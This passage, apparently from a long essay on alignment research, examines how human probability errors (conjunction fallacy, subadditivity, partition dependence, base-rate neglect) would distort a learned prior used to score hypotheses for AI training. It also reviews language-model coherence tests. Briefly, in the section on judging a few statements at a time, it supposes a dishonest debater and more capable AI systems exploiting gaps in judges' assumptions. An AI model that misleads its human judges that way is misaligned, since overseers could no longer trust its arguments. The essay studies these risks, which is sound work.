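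Making the comparison obvious helped only some people. When 142 students saw just the two critical statements, 85% still chose the conjunction. When the shorter statement spelled out that Linda was a bank teller who might or might not be a feminist, 57% rated the conjunction higher. Statistical training did help when people compared the two statements directly. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the conjunction higher.

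Knowing the subject did not protect people from the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an atypical symptom above the atypical symptom alone. Averaging the rankings of a panel of experts would therefore preserve the error.

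The experiment most like evaluating a hypothesis took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

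On the log scale that a search would use, adding the invasion raised the forecast probability by 1.2 nats, when it should have lowered the probability. If the forecasters believed that one suspension in three would come with an invasion, the correct change was −1.1 nats, and the total error was 2.3. Other additions had smaller effects: a dramatic rise in oil prices raised the estimated probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption by 0.5 nats, and a Californian earthquake raised students' estimates for a deadly flood by 0.3 nats.

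Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the fallacy, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere. They regarded it as an extreme symptom of a more common tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever seems typical or comes easily to mind. A person can overrate a detailed hypothesis by several nats without violating the conjunction rule.

### Whether people misread the question

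Critics have suggested that participants understood the words differently from the experimenters. Next to "feminist bank teller", "bank teller" might seem to mean one who is not a feminist. "Probable" might be taken to mean something like "believable", and "and" has several uses in ordinary speech. A misreading would be easier to fix than an error of reasoning, since better instructions might be enough. But if most judges shared the misreading and no one corrected it, it would distort a learned prior just as much.

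The experiments with separate groups count against the first suggestion, because people who saw only one statement had nothing to contrast it with. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not. In another problem, 72% of 93 people thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set of a Wimbledon final but win the match than to lose the first set. A different group marked which sequences of sets fitted each description, and nearly all read "and" in the standard way.

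Asking people to bet avoids the word "probability". Offered a hypothetical $10 for a correct bet, 56% of 60 students bet on the feminist bank teller, fewer than the 85% who had called her more probable. A second experiment also avoided the word "and". It used a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R), which the experimenters would roll 20 times. Participants chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a G added in front. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one does too. Yet 65% of the 125 people who played for real money chose the longer one, presumably because it has a higher share of green and so looks more like what the die would produce.

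*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites later experiments in which people bet on unique future events and still often committed the fallacy. Paying people for correct answers, or letting them discuss the problem in groups, reduces the fallacy but doesn't eliminate it.

Asking for counts reduces the error more. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher answer to the second question. When asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did. This fell to 11% when people first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Counts suit claims about populations, but it is less clear how to apply them to a one-off claim, such as a forecast about a particular government.

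The psychologist Ralph Hertwig has argued that asking for counts eliminates the effect and that ambiguous wording explains most of it. In 2001 he tested this with Kahneman, who disagreed, and their colleague Barbara Mellers. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people, using a preregistered design and two personality sketches, Linda and a man called James. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and they found no support for the ambiguity explanation. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The fallacy is real, but its strength depends heavily on the material, so results about Linda don't show how strong it would be for a page of claims about economics.

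### Resemblance, support and random error

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy to representativeness, in which people answer a question about probability by judging how well a case matches a type. Linda is more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller, so the conjunction seems more probable. When separate groups ranked the statements by resemblance and by probability, the average ranks correlated at 0.98.

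Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though. Costello and Watts describe experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people judged the eye counts and hair colours of aliens on imaginary planets, where there was no familiar type to match. The fallacy was as common as in problems like Linda's. It was also as common when the two claims were about different people, such as Linda being a feminist and a man called Bill playing jazz, so that nobody had to fit both descriptions.

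Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, compared judgments about people with judgments about poker chips. In the chip task, for example, a single player has ten chips, two of them blue, and wins by drawing a blue one. In a team of two, one player has two blue chips out of ten and the other has eight out of ten, and the team wins only if both draw blue. The team's chance of winning is 0.16, against 0.20 for the single player, but some adults bet on the team. Adults who made this error were also more likely to make errors like the one in the Linda problem, which suggests a common cause. But thinking aloud reduced only the errors about people, so there seem to be separate causes too.

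A second account is that people who are asked how probable a claim is instead report how strongly the evidence supports it. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori have proposed a version of this account. In an invented example, someone who hasn't yet read about Linda gives a 2% chance that a woman of her age is a bank teller and a 0.4% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. Given the description, the correct figures are 1% and 0.8%. The description has halved the probability of "bank teller" and doubled that of "feminist bank teller", so it supports the conjunction and counts against the single claim, although the single claim is still more probable.

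One part of a conjunction can also support another. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of students thought it more probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the second half was about the age of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the corresponding error. If judges report support rather than probability, a learned prior will favour texts whose parts explain one another, which also make better stories, and will neglect how improbable a hypothesis was to begin with.

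Costello and Watts argue that neither account is necessary, because random error alone can produce the fallacy. They suppose that a person estimates a probability by recalling or imagining a sample of cases and counting those in which the claim holds. The person misreads each case with some small probability, d. The cases in which A holds and the person reads correctly contribute (1 − d)P(A) to the count, and the misread cases in which A does not hold contribute d(1 − P(A)). The average estimate is therefore

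(1 − 2d)P(A) + d.

This pulls every estimate towards 0.5. The table shows the effect when A has a probability of 0.05 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.04.

| Claim | True probability | Average estimate if d = 0.10 for both | Average estimate if d = 0.12 for the conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.132 | 0.150 |

If d is 0.10 for both claims, the averages are so close that individual estimates will often fall in the wrong order, and nearly half of people might commit the fallacy. Averaging over many judges restores the right order but leaves the values about three times too high. The gap between the two claims is only 0.06 nats, when it should be 0.22.

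Costello and Watts add that people probably misread conjunctions more often because they have to check two things. If d is 0.12 for the conjunction, its average estimate rises to 0.150, above the average for A. Adding more judges would then only make this mistake appear more reliably in the averages. In this account, each judge's errors are random, but they shift the average systematically, so they show up in training data as a shared bias.

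The Bayesian sampler, a related model, produces the same arithmetic from a different process. In it, people read their samples correctly but know that a small sample is unreliable, so they combine it with a mild prior expectation. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the average estimate as

(N × true probability + β) / (N + 2β),

where N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the prior expectation. Eight samples with β = 1 give exactly the same 0.14 and 0.132 as before. If someone draws only six samples for the conjunction, its average is 0.155, and the fallacy again survives averaging. The adjustment is sensible for any single question, but the answers to several questions then fail to fit together.

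Some good evidence supports this family of models. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. If random error adds about the same amount to every term, the errors cancel and the sum stays close to zero. When Costello and Watts asked 83 people about Irish weather, the average sum was −0.007. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people saw sets of coloured shapes with known proportions. Their estimates for conjunctions such as "red square" varied more and were further from the truth than their estimates for single features.

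The models predict the size of the fallacy less accurately. Costello and Watts fitted theirs to data from Fisk and Pidgeon, who had asked people about 29 conjunctions in ten scenarios. The fitted model's fallacy rates correlated at 0.95 with the observed ones, although the researchers had chosen the underlying probability that fit best for each conjunction. But in the first scenario, people gave the less likely claim 0.21 on average and the conjunction 0.42, while the model's average for the conjunction was 0.22. In all ten conjunctions of a likely claim with an unlikely one, people's average for the conjunction was higher than for the unlikely claim by 0.04 to 0.21, and the model's was higher by 0.01 at most.

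So random error probably explains many of the individual mistakes, and something else adds a large shared bias when one claim is likely and the other is not. The cause of that bias could be resemblance, support, or, as other psychologists have proposed, a habit of averaging the two probabilities. Averaging can't explain everything either, because an average always lies between the two probabilities, and in one problem about a runner, 48% of students ranked the conjunction above both of its parts.

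For a learned prior, knowing when the fallacy is most common matters more than knowing which account of it is right. In Fisk and Pidgeon's data, people committed the fallacy in 61% of judgments that combined a likely claim with an unlikely one, compared with 37% for two likely claims and 30% for two unlikely ones. A search for high-scoring hypotheses could therefore raise the score of an improbable claim that happens to fit the data by adding familiar truths to it.

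### What a thousand claims should cost

Suppose Z contains 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely. The probability that they are all true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Each claim lowers Z's log probability by about 0.01 nats, so together they lower it by about 10. In a text with only 100 such claims, the reduction is about 1 nat, so if readers find the two texts equally plausible, the longer one gets an undeserved advantage of about 9 nats.

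Small errors about single claims also add up over a long text. A judge would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%. But a thousand claims at 99.9% are jointly 37% likely, and using 99% instead again changes the log prior by 9 nats. The prior enters the search's objective only once per hypothesis, but the log prior of a long hypothesis is a sum over many claims, so a consistent error grows with the length of the text.

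This penalty on added detail should keep Z from filling up with ad hoc rules. Suppose one husky photograph looks nothing like the description of huskies in a guidebook for labelling dogs, so readers of the guidebook give the right label a probability of only 0.05. Adding a sentence that says dogs with one particular marking are huskies, whatever else they look like, raises this to 0.95 and improves the fit by 2.9 nats. If the chance that such a rule is true is 1 in 400, the sentence should lower the log prior by 6 nats, and the search should reject it. If readers' judgments lower it by only 1 nat, keeping the sentence improves the total score by 1.9 nats, and the search can do the same for the next odd photograph. The result would be a guidebook that explains every training photograph but is full of false rules. If the added detail makes readers find the text more plausible, the search will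 add it even when it doesn't improve the fit.

Asking people directly for the probability of a long text would not solve this. With a misreading rate of 0.10, no average estimate can fall below 0.10. A hypothesis with a true probability of 0.01 gets an average estimate of 0.108, and one with a true probability of 0.00001 gets just over 0.100, so a true difference of 6.9 nats shrinks to 0.08. Designers who knew the misreading rate exactly could reverse the formula to recover the true probabilities, but for estimates near 0.10, a tiny error in the rate would be larger than the probability they were trying to recover.

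Designers can easily test for violations of the conjunction rule by deleting a sentence from Z, having different judges rate the two versions, and checking whether the shorter one scores at least as high. The rule of total probability supplies similar tests. Designers could also force the learned prior to obey the conjunction rule. This would put nested texts in the right order, but it wouldn't determine by how many nats each sentence should lower the log prior, and most rival hypotheses are not nested.

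### The preference for precision

Precise claims raise the same problem, because a precise claim implies a vaguer one. "Between 2.4 and 2.6" can't be more probable than "between 2 and 3". But precise statements are more useful, and Tversky and Kahneman note that a speaker may reasonably prefer them. In their example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They describe the value of a message as its information value if true, weighted by its probability of being true. They doubt that this preference fully explains the conjunction fallacy, since people also commit it in numerical estimates and bets, but think it might make the conjunction rule harder to appreciate.

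Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the true value to a wide one that contains it. This preference is a mistake in Christiano's objective, though it may be a reasonable way to choose an adviser. The objective already rewards precision through the sum over the data, which rises when a definite, true Z lets people predict the data more confidently. The prior judgment is supposed to penalize Z for being definite. If judges reward precision there too, it is rewarded twice and may never be penalized.

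An entry in Z might give a range for a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. If the background evidence makes every value between 2 and 3 equally likely, narrowing the range to 2.4–2.6 should lower the entry's log prior probability by 1.6 nats. If the data bear on the number and the narrow range is right, a better fit to the data will offset this reduction. If the data don't bear on it, judges who like precision will push the search towards a confident guess, which people will then use to answer questions about the future.

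### Whether a few statements at a time can fix the whole

Since nobody can judge a very long Z at a glance, one might ask people about a few statements at a time and calculate the rest. Multiplying the separate probabilities works only if the statements are independent. Irving gives four near-paraphrases of the claim that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, followed by the claim that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky statements are true or false together, so their joint probability is still about 0.9, and adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.81. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 0.59. For a hundred paraphrases of a single claim, multiplying would give less than 0.00003.

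Sorting statements into independent groups is not a general solution either. A model that generates text can move from huskies to tomatoes through a long series of small changes, with each statement closely related to its neighbours, so there is no natural boundary between groups. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points to a language model that had already produced such sequences, if somewhat messily. Some went straight from a sentence to its opposite, such as from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If Z is the claim that every statement the model can produce is true, one such reversal makes its probability zero. Attaching a probability to each statement might avoid this, but it would make Z even harder to evaluate.

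Rohin Shah suggested a procedure in which two AI systems disagree about the probability of Z. They split the text in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach one sentence. A person then judges how likely that sentence is, given the rest of the text. The procedure relies on the chain rule, by which the probability of a conjunction is the probability of its first claim multiplied by the probability of each later claim given the claims before it. None of these factors can exceed 1, so adding a sentence can't raise the total probability, which rules out the strict form of the conjunction fallacy.

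Errors in the individual judgments remain, and random error now lowers the estimated probability of a long hypothesis instead of raising it. With a misreading rate of 0.10, the average estimate for a claim that is 99% likely is 0.892. Multiplying a thousand of these estimates gives a log probability of −114 nats, when the right answer is −10. People who overrate a long hypothesis when they judge it whole could therefore greatly underrate it when they judge it piece by piece. The search would then favour texts that are too short and leave out true and useful claims.

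The procedure also requires a person to judge one sentence in light of a text too long to read. Irving thought Shah was implicitly relying on what he calls the n-way assumption, which is that the probability of Z can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some manageable n. He hoped something like it might hold, because people seem to evaluate complicated material by framing arguments around a few statements at a time.

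*Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that the assumption can't be true in general. Suppose Z says that the roll is 1 or 2, and also that it is 1 or 3. Now add a third claim about the same roll. (The original example uses "1" as one version of the third claim. With "1 or 4", even the probabilities of the single claims match.)

| Third claim | Each claim alone | Each pair together | All three together |
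|---|---|---|---|
| The roll is 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The roll is 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Someone who knows only the probabilities of single claims and pairs can't tell the two versions apart. One is impossible, and the other is true whenever the die shows 1. A dishonest debater could defend the impossible version by pointing out that every pair of its claims is quite likely.

Larger groups don't remove the difficulty. Suppose nine fair coins are tossed, and for each coin there is a claim that it shows heads. A tenth claim is that the number of heads is odd. Any nine of the ten claims have a joint probability of 1/512, and so do all ten. If the tenth claim is instead that the number of heads is even, any nine still have a joint probability of 1/512, but all ten together are impossible. A judge who can consider at most nine claims at once would see no difference between the two sets.

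Nobody would write a hypothesis about the world in this form, but ordinary texts can contain similarly scattered contradictions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to demand, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it doesn't. A long Z could recommend both in different chapters, and a reader might find each chapter plausible. The contradiction appears only when someone combines the two recommendations with the claims about supply.

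Shah worried that more capable AI systems would eventually find arguments that exploit any gap in the assumption. He suggested increasing n along with their ability. Irving replied that an assumption can be slightly false without being exploitable if there is enough slack to cover its failures, and compared this to numerical methods whose rounding errors stay within known bounds whatever the input. Engineers can prove such bounds for arithmetic, but nobody has one for the dependencies between statements about the world. Irving said he was not sure the scheme works. *Notes on Learning the Prior* proposes classifying the patterns of dependence that break the assumption, so that designers could either exclude them or show that a simple counterargument always exists.

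### Conjunction judgments in language models

Designers would probably build a learned prior from an existing language model, so it matters whether such models assign incoherent probabilities. Recent tests of bias don't always check this. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for a wide range of biases, but its four categories of judgment bias are base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and attachment to the status quo, none of which tests conjunctions. It also found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on the judgment tasks by 4.4%, so telling a model to avoid a fallacy may not be enough.

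Zhu and Griffiths tested coherence directly on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old. They asked each model for the probabilities of the events in 24 pairs, half about English weather and half about politics, and of combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "A and not B". They asked each question separately, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

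The models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms were near zero, and sums with more positive terms were too high, by an amount that grew with the imbalance. Random error and the Bayesian sampler both predict this. With the numbers used earlier, each unbalanced term adds 0.10. The pattern is not very specific, since a model that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce it. But the models' repeated answers to the same question also varied as people's do, most for middling probabilities and least for extreme ones. Larger models were more coherent and consistent than smaller ones, though none was fully coherent.

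That trend suggests current models may do considerably better. The Linda problem would be a poor test of this, because the problem and its solution appear in many textbooks and articles. Starting with a coherent model also would not guarantee a coherent prior. Training a model to imitate the forecasters in Istanbul would reward it for giving the invasion and suspension together a probability of 0.47% and the suspension alone 0.14%, even if it had initially given the suspension alone the higher probability.

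## How the list of alternatives changes their probabilities

The conjunction fallacy involves two claims, one of which includes the other. People also make errors across whole sets of alternatives, even when every pair of their answers is in the right order. In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was due to cancer at 18%, to a heart attack at 22%, and to some other natural cause at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other people, asked for the probability of death from any natural cause, answered 58%. The two figures should match because the three categories cover all natural causes without overlapping.

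This is called subadditivity, which means that the parts of a hypothesis, judged separately, receive more total probability than the whole. These judgments don't violate the conjunction rule, because each part received less than the 58% given to the whole, so the error appears only when someone adds up the parts.

Partition dependence is a related error. People start by giving equal probability to each alternative a question lists, so the probability they give a hypothesis depends on how many others are listed. Their answers may still add up to 1, so checking the total doesn't reveal the problem.

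### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain subadditivity by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the judge. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A is a broad description that covers two narrower ones, A1 and A2. The theory assumes that

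s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Naming the parts of A can raise its support, because the names remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more prominent. For example, people gave a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide". Asking people to judge each part separately can raise the total further.

Someone who judges a single hypothesis compares it with "anything else", without listing the alternatives. Suppose four hypotheses each have a support of 1, but a judge who lumps three of them together gives them a combined support of 1.5 instead of 3. Each hypothesis, judged on its own, then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the four probabilities add up to 1.6.

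In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 Stanford students and staff that each of several college students majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course that each had taken. Participants judged the probability of one major at a time. All but 7 gave probabilities that totaled more than 1, so averaging over judges would preserve the error. Koehler and colleagues cite similar results from physicians and options traders. Other experimenters found more subadditivity when they divided people's attention during the task, so hurried judges would probably supply worse training data.

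The inflation was also uneven, so it could change how hypotheses rank. The totals were higher when the student had taken a course typical of social scientists, such as statistics, than when the course was French literature or physics. The proposed explanation is that a judge who sees good evidence for one hypothesis puts less effort into considering the others. Evidence that fits all the hypotheses about equally therefore raises the probability judges give each one, when it should barely change them. A learned prior might overrate hypotheses on subjects where judges can easily find reasons to believe almost any of them.

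Costello and Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that random error could also produce subadditivity. In their model, people misread cases at a rate d, which adds a constant d to every estimate. Separate estimates for three parts therefore include d three times in total, while a single estimate for the whole includes it once, which leaves a gap of 2d. The gap of 15 percentage points in the causes-of-death experiment would require a d of 0.075, which is not implausible. The model also implies that the estimates for a claim and its negation add up to 1 on average, as people's estimates usually do. But it doesn't obviously explain why naming the parts within a single question should change the answer.

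### When naming examples lowers a probability

Karmarkar (2022) summarises research in which listing the causes of an outcome made it seem more likely, in areas including medical survival, financial audits and product failures. But *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) found that naming some examples makes an outcome seem less likely.

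One problem described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Some participants instead read "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others read "horses or some other types of pets". Across such problems, the average judgment was 56.2 with no example, 57.3 with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6 with an atypical one such as horses. Memorising the examples beforehand did not affect judgments, so the examples had an effect only when they were part of the question.

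Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The suggested reason is that a broad description already brings typical examples to mind, so naming them adds little. Naming atypical examples, such as these three diseases, makes people think of those instead.

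The variety of the examples in a description also affects how probable people judge it to be. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai (*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*) compared descriptions such as "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" with "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Overall, people gave higher probabilities to descriptions with more varied examples, although both versions cover the same cities.

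When people judge the probability of each part separately, the total is reliably too high, but including examples in a description can raise or lower its judged probability. Examples are still a problem for a learned prior, because the search controls the wording of Z. It could keep varied, convincing examples and drop weak ones, raising Z's rating without changing what Z claims.

### What people leave out

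A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort the ways something can go wrong. For a car that won't start, it might have branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". If someone deletes the ignition branch, its probability should move to "all other problems".

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that people were quite insensitive to possible causes left out of a fault tree. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that problem seem more important.

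Experience doesn't reliably prevent this. In another experiment, 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people judged whether a fictional lost person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left thought it more probable than those who first considered scenarios inside the area.

### Equal starting shares

The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated partition dependence in 2003 by rewording questions. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and so a starting probability of 1/2, but asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, and so 1/7.

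The effect persisted when people had some evidence. Participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and estimated the applicant's chance of getting an offer. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. The table gives the average estimates, with the suggested starting share in brackets.

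| Event | Two-outcome wording | Wording that suggests the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% (50%) | 26.7% (14%) |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse scoring title | 27.7% (50%) | 25.1% (14%) |
| IBM's stock rises most out of 30 | 19.8% (50%) | 18.0% (3%) |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 56.8% (50%) | 66.9% (71%) |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 59.9% (50%) | 47.5% (10%) |

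In the weekday question, the full set suggests the higher share, and people's answers moved up with it. This rules out one style of wording lowering every estimate. The difference for IBM could be due to chance, and the difference for lacrosse was significant in only one of two tests. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, judged the replication successful overall but noted that the effects were weaker than in the original.

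Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start with equal probabilities for all the listed events, then adjust too little for what they know. Letting people answer with a range does not remove this bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports it in lower and upper estimates.

In a simple model, similar to one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a judged probability is a weighted average of the probability the evidence supports and an equal share among the listed alternatives. If everyone in the replication adopted the suggested partition, the differences in the table would imply that the weight on the equal share was about 0.04 for IBM, 0.31 for K.T. and 0.47 for the weekday question.

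Suppose a late bus has three possible explanations: traffic, staff shortages and breakdowns. A judge with no evidence gives each an equal share, so traffic gets 1/3. If traffic is instead listed as roadworks, school traffic and commuter traffic, the list has five entries and traffic gets 3/5 in total. The next table shows a judge who has evidence but puts a weight of 0.3 on equal shares.

| Explanation | Warranted by the evidence | Judged in a list of three | Judged in a list of five |
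|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in total | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.39 (0.13 for each variant) |
| Staff shortages | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Breakdowns | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The lead of staff shortages over traffic falls from 0.37 nats to 0.05 without any new evidence about buses. Splitting traffic into four variants would put traffic ahead. Even the probability ratio of staff shortages to breakdowns changes, from 1.9 to 2.05, although neither is reworded. Designers therefore can't remove the problem by using only the ratios within each list.

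### Which hypotheses the trainers show together

If judges assign probabilities to lists of hypotheses, the learned prior's values will depend on who made the lists. A judge with no evidence would give a hypothesis 1/3 in a list of three and 1/30 in a list of thirty, a difference of 2.3 nats. Using random lists of varying length would make much of this error random. But a system that generates candidates will probably write many variants of a familiar explanation and few of an unusual one, which makes the error systematic.

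The damage depends on how designers use the prior. If they keep many hypotheses and add up their predictions, an explanation with many variants gets too much weight. Even if the search keeps only one hypothesis, an individual variant may still benefit. In the bus example, narrowing "traffic" to one of three equally likely variants should lower the log probability by 1.1 nats, but the judged log probability falls by only 0.87 nats. Each such narrowing could therefore give a hypothesis a small undeserved advantage in the search.

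People usually assign too little probability to explanations that nobody listed. Suppose judges with no evidence see three hypotheses and "something else". If they split the probability equally, "something else" gets 0.25, however many explanations it covers. If there is really a 0.6 chance that the right explanation is unlisted, the three listed hypotheses together get 0.75 when they should get 0.4. The fresh human judgments in Christiano's scheme can help only if the search writes out the missing explanation, because judges then see it as a named hypothesis.

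Omissions from Z also affect the prediction judgments. Suppose Z names the causes of 70% of bus breakdowns, and its readers give all other causes a probability of 10% instead of 30%. This lowers Z's log score by an average of 0.15 nats per breakdown, or about 154 nats over a thousand breakdowns. The search can recover most of this loss by adding the missing causes to Z. But a cause that is absent from the old data and matters only for the new questions will remain unnamed, and people who use Z will probably underestimate it.

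### Whether comparing pairs avoids the problem

Barnes proposes showing judges two hypotheses and asking which is more plausible. This removes some of these difficulties because every list has the same length and there is no vague "anything else" to neglect. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, report that when people judge one named hypothesis against another, the two probabilities typically add up to 1, with some exceptions. Carlson and Yates add that direct comparison draws attention to the features that distinguish the alternatives.

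In support theory, the log-odds of A over B are ln s(A) − ln s(B), where s is the support for each hypothesis. So if the log-odds are 1 nat for A over B and 2 nats for B over C, they should be 3 nats for A over C, whatever else the judges have seen. Designers could check whether real comparisons add up this way.

Comparisons still depend on how each hypothesis is described. Suppose "traffic" has a support of 3, but each of its three equally likely variants has a support of 1.5 when judged alone. Each variant is only 0.7 nats behind "traffic", when it should be 1.1 behind. People sometimes even rank a part above the whole. In one experiment, they found more support for Linda being a journalist than for her being "a journalist or a realtor". *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1992) calls this a disjunction fallacy and points out that it has the same logical form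 as the conjunction fallacy.

Numerical comparisons can also go wrong when judges know little about either option. When one group estimated the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and another estimated the probability of the reverse, the two groups' average estimates added up to less than 1. Making each judge choose one option avoids this error.

It is less clear whether choices also avoid partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people either $10 for certain or $50 if a particular stock outperformed the other 29. With the two-outcome wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% when the wording suggested all 30 stocks as possible winners. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that choices are less prone to partition dependence than numerical estimates,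 because the wording had no clear effect on estimates for the same stock either, and Ding and Feldman did not pay participants according to their choices.

Comparisons also give only relative values. These are enough for a search to rank its candidates, but not to estimate the chance that all of them are wrong. The people who receive the winning Z would need that estimate to decide how much to rely on it.

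### Subadditivity in language models

Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4 and other models gave incoherent probabilities. This incoherence includes subadditivity, since the models tended to give "A" and "B but not A" more probability in total than "A or B", even though the first two are separate parts of the third.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a loosely related error in 19 newer models. The researchers asked what percentage each probability word stands for and checked whether the percentages for opposite words add up to 100. They treat a mismatch as a form of subadditivity but note that its mechanism differs from that of dividing an event into parts. Designers could test for partition dependence more directly by giving a model the bus explanations as a list of three and then as a list of five.

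## Base-rate neglect and underreaction to evidence

Suppose 1% of the people in a town have a certain disease. A test detects 80% of cases, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy people. A resident who tests positive has only a 7.8% chance of having the disease. People often give a much higher figure because they concentrate on the test result and forget how rare the disease is. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to a prior frequency, or base rate, such as the 1% here.

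Psychologists have also found an error called conservatism, which means changing one's opinion too little when evidence arrives. The same person can be conservative and neglect the base rate at once. The two errors look like opposites because someone who neglects the base rate seems to overreact to the test.

### Two errors in one formula

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so the prior odds of disease are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the positive test, it is 80/9.6, or about 8.3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which gives 0.084, or a probability of 7.8%.

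To describe what people actually do, researchers add two exponents:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

If c and d are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Conservatism means that c is below 1, and base-rate neglect means that d is below 1. On a log scale, the exponents are weights. The test contributes 2.1 nats in favour of the disease, and the base rate contributes 4.6 nats against it. A person with both exponents at 0.5 counts half of each.

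| c (weight on the evidence) | d (weight on the base rate) | Judged chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |

The person in the last row gives too little weight to both the test result and the base rate. Their answer is almost three times too high because the base rate was the stronger evidence of the two.

An experimenter has to vary the base rate while keeping the evidence fixed to measure d, and vary the evidence while keeping the base rate fixed to measure c. If two hypotheses start out equally probable, the log prior odds are zero, so d makes no difference and only conservatism can appear. This partly explains why experiments in the 1960s seemed to show that people are too cautious, while experiments in the 1970s seemed to show that they jump to conclusions. In a 2019 review of such experiments, the economist Daniel Benjamin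 found that both exponents were below 1 on average.

### Lawyers, engineers and Tom W.

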